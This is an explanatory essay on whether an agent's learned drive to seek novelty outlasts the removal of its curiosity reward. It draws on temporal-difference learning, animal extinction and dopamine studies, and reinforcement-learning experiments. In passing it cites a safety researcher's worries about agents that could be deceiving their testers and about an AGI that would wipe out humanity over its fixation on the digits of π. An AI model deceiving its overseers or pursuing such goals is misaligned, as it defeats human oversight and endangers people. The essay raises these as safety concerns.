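# Does novelty-seeking persist after an agent's curiosity reward is removed?

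## The proposal to switch curiosity off, and what removing a reward means

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which may be a program, a robot or an animal, tries things, receives a reward signal that marks some results as better than others, and learns to do more of what was rewarded. Many tasks give rewards so rarely that an agent acting at random would almost never reach the first one, so designers often add a *curiosity reward*, a bonus for meeting something new, for being surprised or for learning. Machine-learning papers also call it an intrinsic reward or an exploration bonus, and people and many animals seem to have something like it from birth. If the designer later removes the bonus, whether the agent keeps seeking novelty depends on what it learned while the bonus was there.

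*Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which describes one such method, gives the usual argument for the bonus. An agent that wanders at random mostly sees what it has already seen, so it does better to go where its model of the world cannot yet predict what will happen. The paper's example is a cat that bats a mug off a table once, learns the result, and turns to a new box or shelf. The reward for each object runs out as the object becomes familiar, but the agent can keep earning rewards as long as there are new objects.

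### A drive for the early part of training

The proposal to switch the curiosity reward off comes from Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this he means a future machine that could invent technologies and carry out complex projects using methods similar to the human brain's. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), the third post of his online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he divides the brain into two parts and expects engineers to end up with the same division.

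The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. In Byrnes's account, it starts life with random contents and learns everything it knows from experience. The Steering Subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, is specified by the genome rather than learned, and one of its main jobs is to send reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. In his deliberately crude example, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn, so two fairly similar learning systems produce very different animals. Byrnes calls these built-in sources of reward innate drives, or primary rewards. In an AGI, programmers would write the Steering Subsystem's code, including the reward function, more or less by hand.

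Not everyone accepts this anatomy. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes's announcement of the revised series, includes a rough list of supporters and likely opponents. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably reject it. The question of curiosity doesn't require the full theory, only a design in which one component gives reward and another learns from it, so that a programmer can change the reward without altering what the agent has learned.

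Byrnes lists curiosity, with a question mark, among the things a Steering Subsystem must supply for general intelligence to develop. He argues that a new agent knows nothing of the world or itself, so it cannot work out that information would be useful, and something has to push it towards the unfamiliar. In his example, a more experienced AGI trying to invent a better solar cell may look for new information, and even surprises, because it has found that doing so tends to help. At that point, he thinks, the programmers can "probably" turn the curiosity drive off. He also doubts that curiosity would be enough at the beginning, since an agent with no other guidance might spend forever studying the shapes of clouds. He suggests an extra drive to attend to people and language, which might also matter only early on.

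He wants curiosity switched off because it competes with what people want from the agent. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), the tenth post of the series, he gives the extreme case of an AGI so fascinated by the digits of π that it would wipe out humanity to make room for computers calculating more of them. He expects the switch-off to eventually improve the agent's abilities, presumably because the agent would waste less time on novelty for its own sake. But he worries that programmers might wait too long, and that finding the right moment might take trial and error with agents that could be deceiving their testers. He says he has no great answer to that.

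The argument makes it plausible that a competent agent can do without the drive, but it doesn't settle whether the agent would lose the liking for novelty it acquired while the drive was on. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that an agent that needs to behave curiously won't necessarily value curiosity for its own sake. But an agent that was rewarded for curiosity early on has had ample opportunity to acquire that value.

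### Reward, value and policy

A hypothetical robot carries parcels around a large building. Its reward function has two terms, a task reward for each parcel that reaches the right desk and a curiosity reward each time the robot enters a room that its model of the building failed to predict. After some months, the robot opens every unfamiliar door it comes across.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give exact versions of the standard terms. A *reward function* r assigns a number to each state of the world the agent can be in. A *policy* gives, for each state, the probability of taking each available action. The *value* of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there onwards, and they write it as

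V(s) = lim(γ→1) E[ Σₜ γᵗ (r(Sₜ) − r*) ], starting from S₀ = s,

where Sₜ is the state at time t, r* is the average reward per step under the best policy, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting r* keeps the sum from growing without limit as γ approaches one. Many other authors leave r* out and fix γ somewhat below one, which makes for easier arithmetic. If a curiosity reward of 1 lies two steps ahead of the robot, γ is 0.9 and nothing else is in prospect, the spot where the robot now stands has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That stretch of corridor pays nothing itself. All its value comes from the room at the end.

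An agent in training never knows the true value, so it keeps an estimate, its *value function*, and revises it whenever the reward and value it meets differ from what it expected. This difference is the prediction error. Because each room is new only once, the robot cannot build up a lasting estimate for any particular room. But it can learn to assign a high value to unfamiliar doors in general, and that learned value might persist after the curiosity reward is removed.

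In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that agents of this type generally evaluate a plan with the value function, not the reward function. The reward function is applied after the agent has carried out the plan, and its output corrects the value function for next time. His example is the many people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their reward function would score the drug as good, but they refuse it because their value function scores it as bad. So if a programmer deletes the curiosity term overnight, the robot's estimate for an unfamiliar door is the same in the morning as it was the evening before. The robot still has preferences learned from the deleted reward, unlike an agent that never had a reward. Byrnes remarks that if programmers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero from the start, it would emit random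 outputs forever.

Agents also differ in how they use values to choose actions. A *model-free* agent stores a score for each action in each situation and takes an action that scores well. It can have a high score for turning the handle of an unfamiliar door, and it need not represent what lies behind. A *model-based* agent predicts where each action leads and evaluates the result. If a model-based robot gets a floor plan showing that all the remaining doors lead to empty cupboards, it can stop opening them at once. A model-free robot has to open many of the cupboards before it stops.

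Planning of this kind helps the robot less when its own reward function changes. The robot can foresee that a door leads to a new room, but it learned how much to value new rooms under the old reward function. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes a process that learns facts about the world from one that changes desires in response to reward. Being told that the capital of Uganda is Kampala involves only the first. By the same reasoning, telling the robot that its curiosity code has been removed would give it a new fact, which might well change its plans, but would not directly lower the value it places on new rooms.

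### Three ways to take a reward away

The phrase "removing a reward" covers three operations that can have quite different effects.

In *extinction*, the outcome that a behaviour used to produce stops occurring. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets and the experimenter disconnects the dispenser, the rat gradually presses less. The equivalent for the robot would be a building where every unfamiliar door opens onto a room exactly like those it knows. The robot would still receive a curiosity reward if it found something new, but there is nothing new to find.

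In *devaluation*, the outcome can still occur but has lost its value to the learner. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a common way to do this with rats. The rats had learned one action for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets. Researchers let each rat eat its fill from 15 grams of one food for an hour, then put it for ten minutes in a chamber where both actions were available but neither produced food. Because no pellets arrived during the test, a rat that favoured the action for the other food must have been relying on what it had already learned. The researchers later repeated the test with the foods swapped, and offered both foods to check that the rats had gone off the one they had been fed.

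People can adjust in the same way. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, fourteen volunteers chose the stimulus linked to a devalued outcome less often in the first ten unrewarded test trials than in the last ten trials of training. Volunteers from the same group also showed signs of model-based choice in a separate task. This fits the idea that using a model lets a learner respond to a changed outcome before experiencing it again, but with so few participants the evidence for that link is suggestive at best.

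A drug can also block a reward without preventing the outcome that normally produces it. For example, if a person with an opioid addiction takes naltrexone, a later dose of the opioid still reaches the body but lacks its usual effect. Byrnes mentions this as a case of people in effect editing their own reward function.

The third operation removes the reward and also freezes learning. Byrnes discusses setting the learning rate for desires to zero to keep an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in its reward function, but he thinks a blanket freeze is too crude. In the robot's case, the manufacturer would finish training, delete the curiosity term and ship the robot with its values fixed. The robot would then open unfamiliar doors as readily in its last week of service as in its first, because unrewarding doors could not lower its estimate of the value of opening them. Experimenters have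 no simple way to do this to an animal. The closest they come is the unrewarded devaluation test, which withholds the outcome because, according to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, returning it would allow new learning about the reward.

Deleting a curiosity term from an agent's code is a form of devaluation in which the reward is blocked, as long as the agent keeps learning. The building still has as many new rooms, but when the robot opens a door and sees something it did not predict, it receives no reward. Most animal studies of what happens when a reward stops use extinction, in which the pellet itself is missing. A rat can notice this and learn that the lever does not currently work, whereas nothing in the building looks different after the deletion. Evidence from extinction therefore applies only partly to the robot, and applies best where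 the animal is responding to the lost reward rather than to the missing pellet.

Deleting the reward also differs from feeding a rat to fullness. The rat eats the food as its appetite fades, and it feels full. At the moment of deletion, the robot has never entered a new room that gave no reward, so its first choices afterwards cannot reflect the change, however well it plans. After that, it can learn from each new room it enters. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* shows how much such experience of the outcome can matter. Before training, researchers gave rats amphetamine, which makes habits form faster. They later put some of the rats off the food by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. In a test without food, these rats pressed the lever as much as rats that still liked the food, though they visited the food tray less. Once pressing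 delivered the food again, they pressed less, unless they had received eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. The researchers interpreted this drop as punishment by food the rats now found sickening. A new room that gives no reward provides a milder correction, no larger than the bonus the robot had come to expect.

### What could be left afterwards

Four results are possible, and we can't distinguish them by watching the robot open a door. Marklund and colleagues give a human example of this problem. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, but she may do so because she prefers the taste or because she eats vegetables for her health despite disliking them. An assistant that guesses the wrong reason will serve her badly.

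The robot's novelty-seeking may *fade*, so that it ignores unfamiliar doors. It may persist *as an end*, so that the robot opens doors when it has no parcel to deliver and nothing to gain, even giving up some task reward to do so. It may persist *as a means*, which is what Byrnes expects of a competent agent. The robot then explores when a new corridor might shorten its rounds, and stops once it has a complete floor plan. Or it may persist *as a habit*, so that the robot opens a door because it sees one, whatever the result is now worth. These outcomes can overlap. A robot that explores mainly to find short cuts may also have a habit of trying handles, and one that at first values new rooms for themselves may stop after enough of them have brought no reward.

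For anyone who wants curiosity switched off for Byrnes's reason, the worry is that the agent will seek novelty as an end, and Marklund and colleagues show how much harm mistaking a means for an end can do. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with no reward. Occasionally it can pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to a goal with a large reward, after which it must wait again. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the wait lasts a hundred steps. A round trip then takes 102 steps and yields a total reward of 99, a little under 1 per step. If the designer's reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, staying there yields 5 per step and the round trip only about 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step. They prove that in this environment even a slight mixing of value into reward has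 this effect, provided the goal's reward is large enough and the agent can reach it only rarely.

Their theorem concerns an error in the reward function, which further training would not remove. The robot's reward function is now correct, and any error is in its learned values. Further experience can correct those if the robot is still learning and still opens doors.

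## How the learned value of novelty fades once the reward stops

Agents usually correct their learned values by a rule called temporal-difference learning. Each time the agent moves from one situation to the next, it revises its estimate for the one it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent has left and s′ the one it has reached. V(s) is the agent's estimate of future reward from s onwards, r is the reward it received on the way, and γ discounts later rewards. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted reward the agent now expects, minus the reward it had expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update. The arrow means that the new estimate replaces the old one.

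The rule has no term for why a reward has changed. When a programmer deletes the parcel robot's curiosity reward, r for entering a new room drops to 0, and the robot's estimates fall as they would after any reward that was lower than expected. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the human equivalent, in which the process that gives someone a new desire after a pleasant experience can also remove desires. For example, a depressed person finds that old pleasures have become unpleasant and stops wanting them.

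### Decay, door by door

Suppose for now that the robot treats all unfamiliar doors as one situation, has learned a value of 1 for standing in front of one, and finds nothing else of value beyond them. Let α be 0.1. At the first door after the deletion, the prediction error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the robot's estimate drops to 0.9. At the second door, the error is −0.9 and the estimate drops to 0.81. The estimate keeps falling by a tenth of its current value at each door, reaching about 0.35 after 10 doors and 0.12 after 20. It approaches zero but never goes below it, because the robot receives no punishment, so the robot ends up indifferent to novelty rather than averse to it.

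How fast the value fades depends on α. Agents built on large neural networks usually learn in much smaller steps, and with α at 0.01 the robot would need about 105 doors for the value to fall to 0.35.

The robot has also learned a value for the corridor, because the corridor leads to the door. Suppose γ is 1, so that distance alone doesn't lower a value, and the robot updates the corridor's value before the door's, since it reaches the corridor first. On the first trip, the corridor and the door are both worth 1, so the error is zero and the corridor keeps its full value. On the second trip, the door is worth 0.9, and the corridor's value falls to 0.99. The table continues the calculation and adds a step before the corridor.

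| Unfamiliar doors opened since the deletion | Value at the door | Value in the corridor | Value one step before the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The tendency to approach novelty therefore lasts longer than the value of the new things. After opening ten doors without a reward, the robot would still value setting off down the corridor at about three quarters of the original level.

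The length of this lag depends on the algorithm. Many agents keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited situations, so that one error also corrects the values of the steps leading up to it. In *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards*, Song and Fellous (2014) use a trace setting of 0.9 in their model of extinction in rats. A setting of 0 produces the lag in the table and a setting of 1 removes it, so their model would lag much less.

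### When the agent has something else to do

The update rule specifies how values change but not how they determine behaviour. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) make this point about animals in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. Researchers typically assume that an animal's response reflects its estimate of value. The simplest assumption for the robot is that it is greedy, meaning it always takes the option with the highest value.

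Suppose the robot can return to the depot, worth a fixed 0.2, instead of opening a door. After 15 unrewarded doors, it still values an unfamiliar door at 0.21, so it opens another. After 16, the value is about 0.19, and the robot returns to the depot. From then on it never opens an unfamiliar door, so it gets no experience that would correct the remaining 0.19 in its value function. A robot that had to commit at the start of the corridor, with no chance to turn back at the door, would go on for 29 doors.

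The remainder has no effect while the depot is worth 0.2. But if parcels become scarce and the depot's value falls to 0.1, the robot resumes opening doors and stops after six more. Someone who tested the robot in a busy month might conclude that its novelty-seeking had gone, when the depot was only worth slightly more to it than opening doors.

An agent that sometimes acts at random will slowly lose what remains of the learned value of novelty. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call this undirected exploration, because the agent chooses exploratory actions without using knowledge of what it has yet to learn. If the robot picks at random between the door and the depot on one choice in ten, it opens an unfamiliar door about once in twenty choices. Halving the remaining value takes about seven doors, or 140 choices.

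### Particular places or novelty in general

All of this assumes that the robot stores one value for unfamiliar doors as a class. If it instead stores a separate value for each room, the outcome is quite different.

How quickly the curiosity reward for one place shrinks depends on the formula. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse a bonus equal to one divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has had an observation, including the current time. The agent gets 1 the first time, 0.71 the second, 0.5 the fourth and 0.1 the hundredth. In their example, with only four possible observations, the long-run average of the bonus is zero whatever the agent does.

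So the values of particular rooms fade even if nobody deletes the curiosity reward. If a robot learned a separate value for each room, it would have none for rooms it had never entered, and after the reward was deleted it would, at most, briefly prefer rooms it had visited only a few times. To seek out new places, it must have learned to value a general feature they share, such as unfamiliarity. Training with a curiosity reward favours this because unfamiliarity always predicts the reward, while room numbers and carpet colours predict it only for a while.

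The simplest value function of this type multiplies each feature of a situation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, a study of how fear returns after extinction, gives a learning rule for such a sum in which each weight changes by the learning rate times the feature's strength times the prediction error. An absent feature has a strength of 0, so its weight doesn't change. The error depends on the combined prediction of everything present, as in the older Rescorla–Wagner rule, which *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission* gives as ΔV = α(λ − ΣV), where λ is the size of the outcome and ΣV is the total prediction.

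Suppose the robot has two features, "unfamiliar" with a weight of 1 and "east wing" with a weight of 0, so every unfamiliar door in the building is worth 1. After the deletion, the robot works only in the east wing. At the first new room there, the error is −1. Both features are present, so both weights fall by 0.1, to 0.9 and −0.1, and the next unfamiliar door in the east wing is worth 0.8. After ten such doors, the next is worth 0.11. The weight on "unfamiliar" is now 0.55, so an unfamiliar door in the west wing has lost almost half its value, although the robot has not opened one there since the deletion.

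Unrewarded novelty in one place therefore lowers novelty-seeking everywhere, but doesn't eliminate it. If the robot only ever opens new rooms in the east wing, the weights on "unfamiliar" and "east wing" fall by equal amounts, and the weight on "unfamiliar" settles at 0.5. It falls further if the robot also visits familiar rooms there. The negative weight on "east wing" leads the robot to expect something bad in those rooms, nothing bad happens, and that weight rises back towards zero. Each unrewarded new room then lowers the weight on "unfamiliar" more than it otherwise would. If the robot visits one familiar east-wing room for every new one, the weight on "unfamiliar" is about 0.32 after 20 new rooms, compared with 0.51 without those visits.

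A neural network learns its own features and has far more than two. An agent that represents new rooms and new scientific questions with largely separate features could lose all interest in new rooms but keep most of its interest in new questions. How far a correction spreads would depend on which situations the agent learned to treat as alike while it still received the curiosity reward.

### Planners, and agents without a value function

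A model-based planner uses these same weights to value the places it imagines. If "unfamiliar" still has a weight of 0.55, that weight adds to the value of every imagined new place, including places the robot has no practised route to. For example, the robot might consider asking the caretaker for the key to a locked basement. If it learns values only from real rewards, imagining the basement produces no prediction error, so the weight stays the same however often the robot considers the plan.

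Once real experience lowers the weight, the planner responds faster than an agent with stored values for each step, because it has no separate corridor value to update. When the value of a new room falls to 0.35, so does the value of any plan whose only attraction is that room (with γ at 1). Some planners also learn to predict rewards and practise on imagined experience. For them, a modest number of unrewarded rooms could train the reward predictor to expect no reward from new rooms, and imagined practice could then reduce the agent's remaining tendency to seek them.

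Other agents have no value function. Amin and colleagues describe policy-search methods, which represent the policy directly and adjust it to increase the expected reward. In the simplest version, the agent strengthens each choice in proportion to the reward that followed it, so a reward of 0 has no effect. A robot that opened 95 per cent of the unfamiliar doors it passed would keep doing so unless another choice earned a reward and displaced this one.

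Displacement can be slow, because the robot rarely tries the alternative. If returning to the depot gives a reward of 0.2, a single adjustable number sets the odds of opening a door, and the learning rate is again 0.1, the robot needs about 1,250 choices on average before it opens only half the doors. This is only loosely comparable to the greedy robot's 16 doors, since the learning rate here applies to a different quantity. But without an expected reward to compare against, a reward of 0 does not weaken the choice that led to it. Many practical versions add this comparison by subtracting the average of past rewards, so that a reward of 0 counts as worse than usual and makes the choice less likely.

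Actor-critic agents train both a policy and a value function, often with the same prediction error. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a variation on this design with planning added. In such agents, the value function can fade before the policy does. The errors at successive doors are −1, −0.9, −0.81 and so on, so their sum never falls below −10, however many doors the robot opens. As the errors approach zero, the value function predicts almost no reward and the policy barely changes. If early training made the tendency to open doors strong enough, it could survive until a better-rewarded choice weakened it.

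### Dopamine recordings during extinction

Animal research can test whether brains use anything like this rule. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in short bursts when a reward is better than expected, and their firing drops when it is worse. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that in a task with several steps, the activity of monkeys' dopamine neurons quantitatively matched the temporal-difference error, including its rise and fall as the expected sum of future rewards changed from step to step. Causal evidence comes from rat experiments, summarized by Sadacca (2016), in which very briefly stimulating or inhibiting likely dopamine neurons was enough to restore the learning that positive or negative errors normally drive, at least in some procedures. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues ran one of these experiments and used extinction as one of their two procedures.

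If the rule holds in extinction, dopamine should dip when the expected reward fails to arrive, and the dips should be largest at the start and disappear once the animal stops expecting the reward. The dopamine burst to the predictive cue should also fade. Song and Fellous summarise earlier recordings in which the burst faded and an inhibitory response to the cue replaced it. Pan, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Tripartite mechanism of extinction suggested by dopamine neuron activity*, built a temporal-difference model on such findings. The model stores positive and negative weights separately, so extinction can add a negative weight and leave the positive one largely intact. This helps the model reproduce the return of an extinguished response after a pause.

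In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking*, Weber, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) tracked dopamine throughout extinction in 11 rats, using a fluorescent sensor in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. The rats spent four days learning to press a lever for two food pellets and a brief light, then six days in which pressing produced neither. On the first of those six days, dopamine rose slightly before the press and dipped below its baseline from about 0.7 to 7.5 seconds after it. By the sixth day, the rats pressed far less, and the researchers could detect neither the rise nor the dip.

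The pattern matches the rule's prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The dopamine signal also dipped after the press on the last day of training, when the pellets still came, so missing food cannot fully explain the dip. The signal did not differ significantly between the first and last extinction days in a direct comparison, and one rat did not press at all on the last extinction day.

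The order of events is clearer in a mouse study by Bouabid, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Distinct spatially organized striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics*. The mice learned that a light and a tone were each followed by water three seconds later. The researchers then cut the chance of water to 20 per cent for one cue and 80 per cent for the other. Within a few trials, dopamine in the upper front part of the striatum began to dip after the cue that had lost most of its value. Anticipatory licking fell later, by a median of 27 trials for the light and 22 for the tone. This is what one would expect if prediction errors come first, the value sinks gradually, and behaviour changes when the value gets low enough. However, the dopamine data came from only four mice, the gap varied widely, and the researchers reduced the reward without stopping it.

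They also found that acetylcholine release in the same region rose after the devalued cue as dopamine dipped. When they blocked acetylcholine release there in another group of mice, the animals learned the link between cue and water normally but did not significantly reduce their licking when the water became rare. An artificial agent uses a single update rule for raising and lowering values. If a brain needs something extra to lower them, a good account of how an animal comes to like novelty won't necessarily predict how fast it stops liking it.

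In fear extinction, unlike reward extinction, the prediction error should be positive, because the outcome is better than predicted when an expected shock fails to arrive. Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning*, found that 10 of the 40 dopamine neurons they recorded in mice fired when the shock was omitted. They did so early in extinction, while the omission was still surprising, and the strength of the signal correlated with how well the mice learned.

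In other respects the simple rule fits animals poorly. Song and Fellous offered rats food from a pair of tweezers, with a pellet on 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of presentations, and then presented only empty tweezers until the rat ignored them five times in a row. By the arithmetic above, a learner that was rewarded half the time starts extinction with a value of 0.5 and drops below 0.2 after nine trials, compared with 16 for a learner that was rewarded every time. With 20 training trials, however, the rats took longer to give up on the 50 per cent tweezers than on the 100 per cent ones. Song and Fellous explain this with an arousal signal that speeds up learning and is stronger when the end of the reward is more surprising. In their account, a rat that was rewarded only half the time is less surprised when the food stops, so it learns more slowly that the food is gone.

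Curiosity rewards are irregular because some unfamiliar places are surprising and others are not. Once the reward stops, this irregularity would not make the learned value of novelty fade more slowly in an ordinary temporal-difference agent with a fixed learning rate, but it might in a brain-like agent with something similar to arousal.

Researchers also disagree about what the dopamine signal means. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that animals mainly learn which cues came before a reward. On this view, unrewarded cues lower the animal's estimate of how often rewards come but leave the older association in place, which would explain why licking returned within a few trials when rewards resumed.

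*Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* describes the animal experiment closest to deleting an agent's curiosity reward. Mice pressed a lever that triggered a laser, which directly activated their dopamine neurons. When the laser was switched off, the lever still retracted after each press, and only the stimulation was missing. The mice reduced their pressing immediately, whereas animals that work for food usually slow down gradually. Deleting a curiosity reward similarly leaves the environment unchanged, so this result suggests that novelty-seeking could fade faster than food experiments imply. However, pressing one lever is a much narrower habit than seeking novelty, and the mice had only one place in which to learn that it no longer worked.

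## Artificial agents whose exploration bonus was switched off

Deleting a reward and freezing what an agent has learned is easier in a program than in an animal, because it takes a line or two of code. In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) did both to agents that had learned two small tasks with a curiosity reward.

### A bonus that stayed in the table

Both tasks take place on a grid. In Cliff Walking, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, which sends it back to the start. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a fall. In Taxi, on a five-by-five grid, it has to pick up a passenger at one marked spot and drop them off at another. A correct drop-off earns 1, and a pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place earns −0.1. The agents used Q-learning, a model-free method that stores its learned values in a table. The bonus was 0 the first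 time an agent took an action in a given situation and −1 every time it repeated that action there.

Some agents learned a single table from the sum of the task reward and the bonus, which is the usual practice. Others kept two tables, Q for the task reward and U for the bonus, and chose the action with the highest Q + κU, where κ sets the weight of exploration. When κ is 0, the choice depends only on Q.

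After 30 episodes of Cliff Walking, the researchers set the bonus weight to 0 and stopped all learning. Over 100 runs, the agents with two tables kept performing well, and their returns jumped at the switch-off because they no longer made detours. The single-table agents' returns dropped sharply. In another version, the researchers switched exploration off after 20 episodes and on again 10 episodes later, and both kinds of agent then kept improving at a similar rate. The single-table agents had evidently not lost what they knew about the task.

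In Taxi, the researchers tried switching off exploration after 100, 300 or 500 episodes, and the single-table agents never reached an acceptable policy. They also tried basing the cutoff on each agent's performance. After each episode, the agent made five test trips without exploring, and exploration stopped once all five scored above 0.1. The table compares the results with those of an agent that had no bonus and sometimes acted at random.

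| Agent | How often it reached the target | Episodes needed | Average return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, some random actions | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Bonus in a separate table | 9 of 10 | 111 | 0.08 |
| Bonus added to the task reward | 9 of 10 | 242 | −33.26 |

The single table doesn't record which reward a value came from. Suppose an agent has gone left ten times and never right from a particular square, with the learning rate of 0.1 that Morere and Ramos used. The first move left gave a bonus of 0, and the other nine gave −1 each. Ignoring whatever happens after the step, the bonus has contributed −0.61 to the value of going left. If left is the way to the goal and the task reward has contributed 0.5, the table holds the sum, −0.11. Right still has its starting value of 0, so the agent turns right. Removing the bonus changes future rewards but not the stored −0.11. An agent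 with a separate table for each reward holds 0.5 in one and −0.61 in the other, and it turns left when κ is 0.

During training, the agent would correct the wrong turn, because each repeated move to the right would also carry a penalty of 1. After three such moves, the value of moving right would be −0.19, and the agent would go left again. The bonus keeps the agent switching between its options, and when learning stops, each square keeps whichever option happened to be ahead. An agent with a fixed table also takes the same action whenever it returns to the same situation. Since a wrong pick-up leaves the taxi where it was, the agent might repeat it until the episode ends. This would fit the score of −33.26, which amounts to more than 330 mistakes per episode if it counts only the task reward.

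The agents that did so badly had just passed a test of five trips. A trip in Taxi can start on any of 25 squares with any of 12 pairs of pick-up and drop-off points, so five good trips cover very little of the table. Anyone who tests an agent briefly before removing its curiosity reward could also overestimate how much it has learned.

Because learning had stopped, this is evidence that the bonus was stored in the learned values. It does not show how well the stored part would resist extinction, because an agent that cannot learn also cannot unlearn. Morere and Ramos state that they froze the values in Cliff Walking. For Taxi, they describe the method as a way to stop learning automatically. The experiment corresponds to the parcel robot whose manufacturer deletes the curiosity term and ships the robot with its values fixed.

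Further learning would have helped, though perhaps less than one might expect. The robot's positive value for unfamiliar doors leads it to them, and there it learns that they no longer give a reward. A penalty for the familiar is harder to unlearn. In the example, the agent avoids going left because of the leftover −0.61, and only going left could correct that value. An agent that never acts at random could keep turning right forever.

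Calling the leftover behaviour novelty-seeking would also be a stretch. The frozen agent favours the actions it had rarely tried before learning stopped, and it keeps favouring them even after taking them a thousand times, because its table has no entry for novelty in general.

### Old bonuses in the replay memory

*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) tested agents that kept learning throughout, on a 40-by-40 grid with one goal. Each agent started with 20 episodes of experience from a skilled agent, enough to show where the goal was. An agent that learned from the task reward alone soon settled on the best route, while one that also received a bonus for rarely visited places kept wandering off to explore.

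The bonus followed the square-root formula that Viteri and colleagues analyse. It is still 0.01 after 10,000 visits, and the policy leans towards novelty as long as the bonus is above zero. Designers cannot make it shrink much faster without losing a theoretical guarantee. The theory that Whitney and colleagues cite guarantees that the agent ends up with the best policy only if the bonus falls more slowly than one divided by the number of visits. In larger environments, the agent may never make enough visits for the bonus to become small. Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, found that the bonuses used in practice stay large enough throughout training to bias the policy.

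Another problem is the way many agents store experience. They keep a *replay memory*, a list of past steps that they sample repeatedly to learn. Each entry usually contains the situation, the action, the next situation and the total reward, with the bonus already added in. The stored bonus is therefore the one that applied when the agent took the step, even if the place has since become familiar. Whitney and colleagues say such agents explore slowly partly because they pursue a mixture of old bonuses.

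An agent that learns from a replay memory can keep valuing novelty long after its designer deletes the curiosity reward, because the memory still holds old bonuses. Suppose a parcel robot used to receive a bonus of 1 for each unfamiliar door it opened. Its replay memory holds a million steps, is full on the day of the deletion, and replaces its oldest entry at every new step. After 100,000 steps, nine tenths of the memory still dates from before the deletion. If door openings are spread evenly through the memory, the robot learns from an average bonus of 0.9 per unfamiliar door, and its value for such doors stays near 0.9. After 500,000 steps the value is near 0.5, and the last old bonus drops out only after a million steps. By then the robot may have opened thousands of unrewarding doors. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no replay memory, 20 doors would be enough to bring the value down to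 0.12.

The designer can easily fix this by emptying the memory, which loses useful experience, or by storing the two kinds of reward separately and dropping the bonus. Whitney and colleagues store only the task reward and recompute the bonus whenever the agent learns from a step. Their method, DEEP, also trains two policies from the same memory, one on the task reward alone and one on the bonus alone. During training, the agent picks actions that both policies favour by multiplying the probabilities they give each action. In the test, it uses only the task policy. On the grid, this agent learned the best route as fast as the one without a bonus, and it explored far more than the one with the bonus added to the task reward.

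They then tested the agents on eight simulated robot-control tasks, four standard ones and four harder versions with scarcer rewards and a fixed start. Adding a bonus to the reward made an ordinary agent much worse on two of the standard tasks and no better on the other two. On the harder versions, it helped on two and hurt on two. DEEP was never worse than the agent without a bonus. The researchers also tried an in-between design, with separate value functions for the two rewards and a single policy that pursued their sum. It never did better than adding the bonus to the reward, so separate value functions alone evidently don't explain DEEP's better results.

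### Designs that keep curiosity separate

The idea of learning task values and exploration values separately predates its use in deep learning. In *The many faces of optimism*, Szita and Lőrincz (2008) pointed out that when an agent has one value function for the environment's rewards and another for exploration bonuses, changes to the weight on exploration take effect at once, so setting it to 0 switches exploration off immediately. They added that the task values can converge even if the exploration values never do.

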